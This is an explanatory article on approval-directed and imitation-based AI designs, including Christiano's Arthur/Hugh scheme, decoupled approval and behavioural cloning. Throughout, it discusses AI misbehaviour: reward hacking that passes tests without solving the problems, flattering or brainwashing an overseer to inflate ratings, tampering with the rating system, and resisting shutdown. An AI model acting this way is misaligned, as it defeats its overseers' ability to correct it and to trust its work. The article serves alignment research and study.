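# Approval-directed and imitation-based agents as alternatives to explicit utility functions

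## What goes wrong when a machine is given an explicit goal

Approval-directed agents and imitating agents are two proposed designs for artificial intelligence (AI) in which nobody writes down a goal for the machine. An approval-directed agent is guided by a person's judgment of its actions, and an imitating agent by a person's behaviour. Both designs respond to a problem with the more familiar plan, in which designers state a goal and build a machine to pursue it as effectively as possible. A capable enough machine may achieve the goal exactly as stated, but in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

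### Agents, rewards and utility functions

In this field, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is its rule for turning situations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings are set by training because no programmer could choose them by hand.

Supervised learning trains a model on examples labeled with the right answers. For instance, people label photographs "cat" or "no cat", and an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. If the examples are situations and the labels are what a human did in them, the same procedure produces a policy that copies humans.

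Reinforcement learning trains an agent without giving it the right answers. The agent tries actions, the results are scored with a number (the reward), and training makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, explains the method with a mouse in a maze. The mouse can turn around, move, wait, gnaw or jump. Food counts in its favour and traps count against it, and after a great many mazes it has learned which combinations of moves collect the most food for the fewest traps. People use the method because nobody has to show the mouse a route, but this also means they cannot be sure in advance what the mouse will do. With only three possible moves and ten steps, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different sequences.

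A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, the standard theory multiplies the utility $U$ of each possible outcome $o$ by its probability given the action $a$, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. For example, it chooses an even chance of 30 or nothing, which has an expected utility of 15, over a certain 10. Omissions from $U$ matter for safety because the agent will give up any amount of something that doesn't affect $U$ for the smallest gain in something that does.

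Reward differs from utility in that it is a signal used during training, and the trained network need not aim at reward or at any utility function. But designers using either one have to put what they want into a formula, which is harder than it sounds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer needs a function that scores possible futures by how much happiness they contain, but no programming language has happiness as a basic term. Bostrom expects similar trouble with justice, freedom or democracy.

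### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom calls the resulting failure perverse instantiation, in which the machine satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats the intent of the people who set it. One of his examples is the goal "make us smile". Most people who hear this think of jokes, but a machine that searches through all the ways of producing smiles may find that the surest is to paralyse human facial muscles into a permanent smile. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary on Bostrom's book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributes the surprise to human biases and filters that stop people from considering such solutions. A machine may not have those biases and filters.

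If the programmers see the problem and change the goal to "make us happy", Bostrom expects the machine to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the danger. He expects machines to become capable of acting in the world only gradually, and progress in AI itself to provide the means of controlling them. His objection concerns how likely the catastrophe is, and doesn't remove the gap between the stated goal and what the programmers intended.

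Wolf-Brenner has a more basic complaint, that the concept is vague. Someone who asks for a sandwich without mentioning that he is a vegetarian can hardly accuse the maker of violating his intentions if he gets ham and cheese. People also use AI because it finds solutions they had not thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37 in the second game. The program had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move. Its designers did not intend that move in particular, so the move would count as perverse if every unintended route to a goal did.

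The objection is a good one against loose uses of the term, but distinguishing unanticipated results from unwanted ones answers it. Move 37 surprised AlphaGo's designers, just as frozen faces would surprise the programmers, but only Move 37 achieved what was wanted, a win within the rules. Some cases fall in between. In one experiment that Wolf-Brenner describes, agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and the seekers got over the hiders' walls by surfing on crates, which worked only because of how the simulation handled movement. Whether that is ingenuity or cheating depends on what the researchers wanted to learn from the game.

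Reward hacking occurs when a system gets high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes a model that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Reward hacking therefore does happen, though the harm so far has been much less severe than in Bostrom's examples.

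### Why the missing conditions are hard to supply

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has described three mistakes that make writing a better goal look easier than it is.

The first problem is how much an explicit goal would have to list. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If that probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times for every head. By giving better outcomes lower reset probabilities, the user makes them more likely, so the settings act as a utility function.

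In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky describes a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he gives it a photograph of her and makes the probability of a reset fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, which meets the goal by moving her away from the building. If he adds a condition against explosions, she could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. He could keep adding conditions, but he wants her alive, unburnt and preferably not terrified, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her but not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of the morality behind it, because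 nobody can tell beforehand which part the next plan will violate.

The device also has a safety feature, an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the device almost certainly resets that future. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it. The device can't distinguish this future from one in which he is content, because it registers only whether someone pressed the button. Any scheme that uses human disapproval to steer a machine has to deal with some version of this problem.

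Yudkowsky's story is about how much information it takes to specify what a machine should value. In May 2024 he added a note saying he had not meant that machines cannot understand what people want. The distinction matters more now than when he wrote the essay, since any current language model can explain why nobody wants the building to explode. That knowledge protects the mother only if the machine is designed to act on it. The harm in the story also depends on the Pump's enormous power. A device that could only choose which fire engine to send would have done little harm with the same instruction.

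If the conditions are too many to write down, perhaps a machine could learn them from examples. Yudkowsky criticises this hope in *Magical Categories*, his term for simple words, such as "smile" or "good", that designers expect to convey a whole morality to a machine. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more powerful machines as their innate values. Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would surely not mistake these for people.

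Yudkowsky's answer is that the training examples do not determine whether molecular smiley faces count as smiles. Suppose the examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits every label, and so does a rule that excludes them. The number of possible rules is vast. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. A rule gives a yes or no for each image, so there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ possible rules. If all of them start out equally likely, one label rules out at most half of those that remain. Examples alone would therefore single out the right rule only after someone had labelled every possible image. A learner can manage with fewer labels because it has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, but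 this bias may not match what the user has in mind.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The neural network did perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back, but no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

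The counting argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to recognising cats, which networks do very well. The trouble starts when a machine acts to bring about whatever its classifier marks as positive, because it then searches for cases where the learned concept differs from the human one. Ordinary photographs contain few such cases. Even a perfect classifier would not be enough. Yudkowsky points out that a machine could classify every face as Hibbard would and still wire real faces into permanent smiles, as in Bostrom's example.

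The remaining mistake is anthropomorphism, in this case expecting a machine to fill the gaps in its instructions as a person would. Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* retells a tutor's story about a programming student whose program printed the total price of some apples and carrots before calculating it, and so always printed zero. When the tutor explained this, the student protested that the right answer was logical and that the computer should put the instructions in the right order. A human assistant would have done so. A reader of the essay pointed out that some programming languages do let the order vary, but somebody had to build that into them.

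People also wrongly expect evolution, which is far less like a mind than a computer is, to find the solutions a human would choose. Some biologists before 1966 believed that group selection would lead predators to restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky recalls in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that when Michael Wade created the conditions for such selection in the laboratory, the adult animals began eating eggs and larvae, especially female ones. The biologists had predicted that evolution would arrive at the solution they had found themselves, but a human search for solutions never reaches eating the young. Someone who checks a written goal for loopholes has much the same problem, because the loopholes that matter are the ones a human search misses.

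### Two designs without a written goal

An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts a human overseer would rate most highly after reflection. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the design, contrasts it with an agent that maximises a utility function.

An imitating agent predicts what a human would do in its situation and does that. It learns from records of human behaviour, and nobody has to tell it which outcomes are better.

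Either design might help because people's judgment and habits already include the conditions that a written goal leaves out. The man in the wheelchair never thought of writing a rule about gas mains, but he would reject the plan to blow one up if he heard it, and a human rescuer would not come up with it. If the machine can draw directly on that judgment or those habits, nobody has to list the conditions.

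There are also reasons to doubt the alternatives. In 2004 Hibbard amended his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness, and Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes. Real systems show a mild form of this problem. According to Singapore AISI, training a chatbot to say things that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. A machine's prediction of its overseer's rating is also learned, so it can fail on unfamiliar cases just as the smile classifier can. Imitation can also rule out moves that people rarely make. By AlphaGo's estimate, a faithful copy of a human Go player would have found Move 37 about once in 10,000 tries.

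Two questions matter for both designs. The first is whether they avoid perverse instantiation or only move it from the written goal to the machine's model of a human. The second is what else the machine inherits from that human along with common sense.

Nobody has built a strongly superhuman agent of either kind. The nearest existing systems are language models, which learn first by imitating human text, then from people's ratings, and increasingly from rewards for correct results. The evidence therefore consists of arguments and thought experiments, proofs about idealised agents, a few small experiments, and the record of the language models. These differ a good deal in strength. A thought experiment like the Outcome Pump can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in a machine that someone might actually build.

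## How an approval-directed agent chooses an action

Christiano set out the approval-directed design in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He calls the agent Arthur and the human overseer Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything at that moment, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

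### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Write $R(a)$ for the rating Hugh would give action $a$ after long consideration, and $K$ for everything Arthur knows. Arthur's rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; E[R(a) \mid K]$$

where "arg max" means the action that makes the expression largest. An agent with a utility function instead takes the action with the highest expected utility, $EU(a)$.

A utility maximiser and Arthur, the approval-directed agent, both pick the action with the highest score. The utility maximiser scores an action by its outcomes, so if a plan's results score highest, it will choose that plan even if everyone would be horrified by it. Arthur scores an action by how highly Hugh, his overseer, would rate it, so outcomes matter only if Hugh would take them into account. In *MONA* (2025), a later training method based on the same principle, foresight likewise comes from the overseer's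 approval and not from the reinforcement learning.

No other procedure would earn Arthur higher ratings, but the highest-rated action isn't always the best one. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. If Arthur had played Go against Lee Sedol, it would have chosen AlphaGo's Move 37 only if Hugh, after long thought, would have judged it a good move. Christiano accepts this limitation. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of its decisions.

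Christiano argues that Hugh gains from using Arthur instead of doing the work himself because the ratings are hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs while he rests. The hypothetical Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real one could, with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. He can even rate very small decisions. If he rates a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves, billions of carefully considered choices could produce a program that plays much better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, though researchers disagree about whether overseers can keep up with more capable agents in this way.

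### Three ways to specify Hugh's approval

A programmer has to turn "the rating Hugh would give" into code. Christiano considers three cases, which differ in the kind of AI component available.

In the easiest case, the component is a question-answering system that can attach a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each action $a$, the program queries this system for the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give $a$ if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. To switch to a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to rewrite the question. This component was hypothetical in 2014. Any current language model will answer such a question, but its answer may be a poor guide to what Hugh would say.

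At the opposite extreme, the component can assign probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer then needs a complete mathematical definition of what Hugh would approve of on reflection. Christiano has proposed such definitions but is hesitant about them. He expects real systems to fall in between and share some human concepts but not all.

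The remaining case is learning from examples, which is closest to how neural networks learn. Arthur keeps a model of Hugh's ratings at each time step, takes the action with the highest predicted rating for the current step, and records what it observes next. Hugh can later rate any action at any past step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur then updates its model.

Christiano expects that Arthur won't try to influence Hugh's ratings, even though learning from them seems to give it a reason to. He compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its rewards and acts to maximize them, and so would try to control whoever enters them. Arthur differs in how it compares actions. Hugh's ratings are like a list with one entry per action. Arthur's choice could raise its rating by picking a better entry, or by changing Hugh so that the whole list changes. Arthur counts only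 the difference between entries, whereas AIXI counts both effects.

Suppose that flattery would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2. In his normal mood he would give an honest report 0.6 and flattery 0.5, and after flattery he would give them 0.8 and 0.7. AIXI compares the honest report in a normal mood (0.6) with flattery in a flattered mood (0.7), so it flatters him. Arthur uses the same forecast of Hugh's mood for both actions. Whatever that forecast is, the honest report's expected rating is 0.1 higher.

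This protection can fail if an action would reverse Hugh's ranking. Suppose Hugh would rate being brainwashed 0 and being left alone 1, but would swap the two ratings if he were brainwashed. If Arthur thinks it will brainwash Hugh with probability $p$, it expects a rating of $p$ for brainwashing him and $1-p$ for leaving him alone. It therefore brainwashes him if $p$ is above one half, which makes its prediction come true. Christiano acknowledges that Arthur's choices depend on its predictions of its own behaviour, and he wouldn't want to use this version in a high-stakes situation.

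Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a similar separation into a training algorithm. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the true rating of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds to the next rating. If the rating is for the action just taken, training favours whatever maximises

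$$\delta(s,a) + E[c \mid s,a]$$

and an action that presses a button to inflate ratings can win. With two separate draws, the inflation goes to an unrelated action. It then boosts each action in proportion to how often the policy already proposes it, so on average it leaves the policy unchanged, and training maximises $\delta$ alone. The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings, as brainwashing does in the example above.

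Arthur would be safer if it predicted how Hugh would judge an action now, before the action has affected him. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a restatement of the idea by a critic of Christiano's proposed training methods, presents this as central to the design. The present Hugh gives the plan to brainwash him a low score, even though the brainwashed Hugh would have loved it. But no human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans involved, so the machine needs a learned substitute for Hugh, which may differ from the real one. The substitute would also be limited by what Hugh knows, so it couldn't evaluate a plan to invent new nanotechnology that relies on concepts he has never met. And a plan might be worded so persuasively that even the present Hugh approves of it, a problem that is the subject of a long separate argument.

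### How Hugh should rate

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh uses the scale. The obvious rule is to give the best action 1 and everything else 0, and Christiano uses a bridge to show what can go wrong. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across, and it puts the probability that the bridge will collapse at 1%. It also expects Hugh to know for certain whether the bridge will hold. If the bridge will hold, Hugh gives crossing 1 and staying put 0. If it will collapse, he gives crossing 0 and staying put 1. The expected ratings are

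$$\text{cross: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

$$\text{stay: } 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$$

so Arthur drives across. All-or-nothing ratings make it take the action that is most likely to be the best, however terrible the result if it isn't.

Hugh can fix this by grading the results. Suppose he gives a safe crossing 1 and a fall into the river 0. He thinks the delay from staying put is a thousandth as bad as the fall, so he gives staying 0.999. The expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, so Arthur stays. If the journey were so urgent that Hugh rated staying below 0.99, Arthur would cross.

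Alternatively, Hugh can ignore what he knows about the bridge and rate the decision using only Arthur's information. If that information implies a 1% risk and there is no urgency, staying put is the best decision, so Hugh rates it 1 and crossing 0, even if the bridge is sound. Arthur would have to find out that the bridge is safe before crossing could get a high rating. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both methods, and that both are easier if Hugh understands which possibilities Arthur is considering.

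Rating actions based on Arthur's information also makes Hugh's job easier. *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the AI knows. Someone who had to score whole futures would need to evaluate billions of years of history in societies very unlike ours. Christiano worries that a person who reflected long enough to do that might end up with different priorities, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He expects fewer surprises from what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

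### What the design is meant to avoid

Christiano's first concern is lock-in. A goal-directed machine with the wrong goal might never correct it, because the correction would be a loss by the standard of that goal. The same can happen with its decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and values into choices), its prior (the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence) or its treatment of infinite values. Arthur needs provisional versions of some of these, but it isn't committed to them. If its decision theory recommends something repugnant, Hugh will rate the action badly and Arthur won't take it. Arthur can also adopt a better theory, or even a better overseer, if Hugh approves of the change.

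This protects only against mistakes Hugh would recognise. The freedom to change overseers is also a weakness, since one mistaken approval could put a worse person in charge.

Another claimed benefit is that the agent shuts down on request. Suppose Hugh tells an AI to turn itself off, but the AI calculates that it would serve him better by staying on. A utility maximiser has a reason to resist, because it can do little for its goal once it is off. Arthur considers only which action Hugh would rate more highly, so it shuts down if he would rate that above staying on. Hugh might approve of it staying on in an emergency, but only if the AI's information justified doing so. Christiano applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might take its user's brain apart to learn what he wants, arguing that an AI needs very little intelligence to predict that the user would object.

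Christiano concedes that this doesn't explain how a machine should reason about its own possible errors. Arthur behaves cautiously because Hugh would want it to, so Hugh is left with the hard part of the problem.

He also expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh doesn't care much and rates proposals superficially, he will get a half-hearted assistant and soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its users and hide the problem from them. The design might not fail gracefully if Hugh approves of actions that conceal the mistake, or if somebody else gains access to the ratings and enters false ones.

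How badly the design fails depends on the kind of mistakes Hugh makes. Arthur maximises the expected rating, so Hugh's random mistakes average out, but his predictable ones don't. If Hugh always overrates plans with confident summaries, Arthur will favour those plans, and the more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one that rates highly mainly because of its summary. If the plans have large effects, the result could be much worse than laziness.

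### Approving the steps of the agent's reasoning

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, which is hard to do well. It must decide which calculations to run and which memories to consult. If it makes those decisions to predict accurately, the approval-directed agent contains a goal-directed system.

Christiano proposes applying the same rule to these internal decisions, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. In an example from his own programming, Christiano had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, and the rule worked poorly. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The resulting component would have made the decision he favoured without having any goal of its own.

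A computer can't check each movement of data for Hugh's approval, because the check itself involves moving more data. At that level, both kinds of agent just follow their programs. A designer of approval-directed agents tries to choose low-level routines that together produce behaviour Hugh would approve of.

Christiano believes internal approval could also stop Arthur from exploiting mistakes in Hugh's ratings. An agent that searches freely for the highest-rated action will find any bad action that Hugh overrates because he doesn't understand it. If each step of the search also needs approval, Hugh would reject the step "look for actions that Hugh will misjudge". *Abstract approval-direction* describes two standards for internal decisions. A designer could have every decision serve to raise $V(a)$, Hugh's considered rating of the final action, but this leaves the agent free to look for mistakes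 in his ratings. Or each internal decision $i$ could have its own approval function $V_i$. Christiano prefers the separate functions where they are feasible.

This helps only if Hugh judges the steps more reliably than he judges finished plans. That is plausible for steps he can read and understand, but a neural network's internal steps are mostly long lists of numbers. Backpropagation, the usual training method, adjusts each of the network's settings according to its effect on a score for the output. Christiano describes this as a crude approximation to separate approval functions, and warns that if it is too crude, training may in effect apply the single standard $V(a)$ to everything. In 2014 he wrote that whether an intelligent approval-directed agent can be built without internal goals was probably the most important question for follow-up research, and guessed that the answer would depend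 on how AI developed. Resistance to exploiting rating errors is the benefit he claims that programmers are currently furthest from being able to implement.

### Does the agent have a goal after all?

Arthur's rule still maximises, since it assigns a number to every action and picks the highest, so one could say that Arthur has a utility function over actions. This differs greatly from wanting high ratings. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explains that approval-directed agents maximise approval of individual actions and do not plan to maximise approval overall. An agent that wanted the highest possible total of ratings might accept a bad rating today for a chance to seize the rating system tomorrow. Arthur wouldn't, because tomorrow's ratings aren't part of today's calculation. Demski also notes a drawback, since systems that plan ahead have obvious advantages.

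Goals can still influence Arthur's actions through Hugh's approval, since people usually approve of actions because of what they expect them to achieve. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano imagines being in Arthur's position with an alien overseer. A sensible strategy would be to watch the aliens, infer what they value from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and help them get it. Some researchers argue that goals are easier to learn than approval, because there is far more data about what people do and what causes what than about which actions a particular overseer likes. Christiano uses the example to reply that Arthur can use all of that data too, and then needs only a few ratings to confirm that the overseer approves of actions with desirable results.

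An Arthur that works like this has an explicit model of Hugh's goals but treats it as an approximation. If the model recommends something Hugh would object to, the objection overrides the model. The man in the previous section whose mother was trapped in a burning building had no such protection, because nothing in his device could override the formula he gave it. Arthur's predictions of Hugh still have to capture the complexity of human values, and any part they miss will also be missing from its behaviour.

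### Whose decision theory governs the result

Hugh's graded ratings for the bridge were effectively utilities. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, examines an overseer who always rates actions this way, by estimating the expected value of a utility function. The overseer uses a decision theory to calculate the score, and the agent uses its own to choose the action it expects to score highest. If the two theories disagree, which one describes the behaviour of the whole system?

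The two theories that Oesterheld considers lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 90% of the time puts \$1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the opaque box empty.

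Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that the agent has taken it. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so the expected value is $0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$ dollars. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $0.1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 101{,}000$ dollars, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. The choice can't change the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more whatever is inside, and the theory recommends taking both.

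Oesterheld writes the overseer's score $r$ in two ways, where $U$ is the utility, $a$ the agent's action and $o$ whatever the overseer observes of the results. Leaving out any private information the overseer has, they are

$$r = E[U \mid a, o] \quad \text{(evidential)}$$

$$r = E[U \mid do(a), o] \quad \text{(causal)}$$

The expression $do(a)$ treats the action as if someone had set it from outside, so the action carries no information about earlier events such as the prediction.

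If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, he learns nothing more about the utility from the action. Both formulas therefore reduce to $E[U \mid o]$, and his decision theory makes no difference. The agent has to predict the amount before it acts, so its own decision theory determines the choice.

Now suppose the money goes to something the overseer values, but he sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. The agent's choice directly causes its score, so causal and evidential agents agree about which action scores higher. Both kinds of agent therefore take one box if the overseer is evidential and two if he is causal.

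| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | Evidential | Either | One box |
| The payoff | Causal | Either | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Either | Evidential | One box |
| Only the action | Either | Causal | Both boxes |

The result supports Christiano's claim about lock-in, because in his design the overseer judges the action without seeing its consequences. He mentioned in 2014 that the overseer's theory would prevail in that case, and Oesterheld later proved it. The proof covers a single decision by an agent that has already formed a model of the world, and it assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

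Oesterheld advises designers who want to leave such judgments to the overseer to have him assign scores before he makes any new observations of the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. His analysis doesn't settle which decision theory a trained agent would follow. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests that it depends on the training signal. Information only about what actually happened pushes an agent toward evidential decision theory, while adding information about what would have happened otherwise pushes it toward causal decision theory. Many real overseers would see both the action and some of its results. In those cases, Oesterheld recommends making sure that the agent and overseer use the same decision theory.

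## How an imitating agent chooses an action, and where exact copying fails

The simplest imitating agent predicts its user's next action and takes it. Christiano calls this a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*. He thinks the idea is more sensible than it first looks, but seriously flawed.

No person is ever in the AI's situation, so Christiano defines the behavior to imitate by imagining the user operating the AI by remote control. The user pursues their own aims but can act only through the AI's outputs, such as motor commands or keystrokes. This gives the AI the well-defined task of predicting the user's next command from its own sensor readings.

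The user may know things that the AI's sensors don't pick up, and the AI has to treat these as unknowns. For example, if the user knows the code to a door and types it in, an AI that doesn't know the code can predict only that the user will type some four digits, so it types a guess. A person who didn't know the code would ask somebody. A copycat therefore does what it expects a better-informed user to do, which may differ from what the user would do with only the AI's information.

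### Learning from recorded actions

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes learning from demonstrations as the dominant way to train robot control. In many early large projects, people produced the demonstrations by operating the robots remotely, a literal version of the remote-control setup. The standard method is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break it into four steps. The designer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model for the policy, chooses a loss function that measures how far the policy's predictions are from the recorded actions, and adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise the loss.

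A common loss function for $N$ recorded situations $s_i$ and human actions $a_i$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy, with settings $\theta$, gives to what the human did. The loss is small when these probabilities are high. If a driver turned right at the same junction in eight recordings out of ten, the loss is smallest when the policy gives turning right a probability of 80%. The agent can then act by drawing from these probabilities, which reproduces the driver's habits in their original proportions, or by always taking the most probable action.

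Nothing in this formula refers to success. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, notes that behavioural cloning rewards only fidelity to the demonstrator. But the agent can use sophisticated methods to predict what the user will do. For a user who plans, the best method may be a planning algorithm.

Imitation is also more common than the name suggests. Christiano points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation and transcription systems copy translators and transcribers.

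A copycat is attractive for safety because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". You can be confident that it won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world, unless you would in its place. Christiano considers this assurance exceptionally simple, robust and easy to understand. Unlike an agent that maximises predicted approval, a copycat also has no reason to search for plans that a person would overrate.

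However, this assurance weakens as the copy becomes less accurate. Small errors can build up, because each one may take the agent into situations that the demonstrations cover less well. Christiano's main objection is that machines and people have such different abilities that an exact copy is usually impossible, and it is then unclear which inexact copy would be best.

### The block-stacking problem

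Christiano's example is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials, the person stacks them in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot is slower. It can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Which should it do to imitate the person as closely as possible?

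A standard measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if $P$ gives any probability to something that $Q$ rules out. Suppose the robot stacks slowly with probability $q$ and fails otherwise. The human never stacks slowly, so

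$$D(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human}) = q \ln \frac{q}{0} + (1-q) \ln \frac{1-q}{0.05}$$

If the robot always fails, $q$ is 0, the slow-stacking term drops out, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0. If it stacks the blocks even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, so the closest copy by this measure is a robot that always fails.

The order of the two distributions matters. In the other direction,

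$$D(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{robot}) = 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{1-q}$$

which is infinite for every robot, because none of them can do the fast stack that the human usually does. This is the direction that behavioural cloning uses. With enough data, its loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the human. If we compare whole trials, the loss can't distinguish a robot that always stacks the blocks slowly from one that always drops them.

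Other definitions of a good copy also favor failure. If the robot should match the human's action as often as possible, always failing gives a match in 5% of trials, and every slow success lowers that figure. If the two should be hard to tell apart, a judge would immediately recognize a slow stack as the robot's but could mistake a collapsed pile for the human's.

The problem remains even without the infinities. Suppose the human stacks slowly once in every 1,000 trials. The robot that minimises $D(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human})$ then stacks slowly and fails in the same ratio as the human, 0.001 to 0.05, so it succeeds about 2% of the time. By this measure, the best copy imitates only the human behaviour that the robot can match, which may be the human's worst.

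We want the robot to build the stack slowly and successfully, which the human never does. So in this case we can't have a guarantee that the agent will do nothing its user wouldn't do, and we wouldn't want one. Christiano concludes that a real imitator's behaviour will depend on how its training happens to approximate a target it can't reach. For instance, a cloned policy might well send the human's fast commands to an arm that can't carry them out, and knock the pile over.

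Remote control helps with part of this. If the person stacks the blocks using the robot's own arm, the recordings contain only movements that the arm can make. But the person may still judge distances better than the robot's software, or react in ways that the policy can't learn to predict.

Roboticists have also tried dropping demonstrations that the learner can't reproduce, or giving them less weight, as the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes. This works if the demonstrator sometimes succeeds in a way the learner can copy. In Christiano's example, it would remove every success and train the robot on the collapses.

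### Repairs and what they cost

A person who knows what the robot can do could slow down. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano turns this into a game with three players. Hugh is the human again, Arthur is now an AI that imitates him, and Eva is another AI that looks at an attempt and guesses whether Hugh or Arthur made it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while always completing the task.

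Suppose Eva learns to recognize Hugh by his 3-second stacks. Hugh then starts taking 10 seconds, so she can no longer use that clue. She can now identify Arthur by a collapsed pile, because Hugh never leaves one, so Arthur does best by stacking slowly. Arthur has learned to do the task although its training never rewarded success. Only Hugh was trying to get the blocks stacked, and Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

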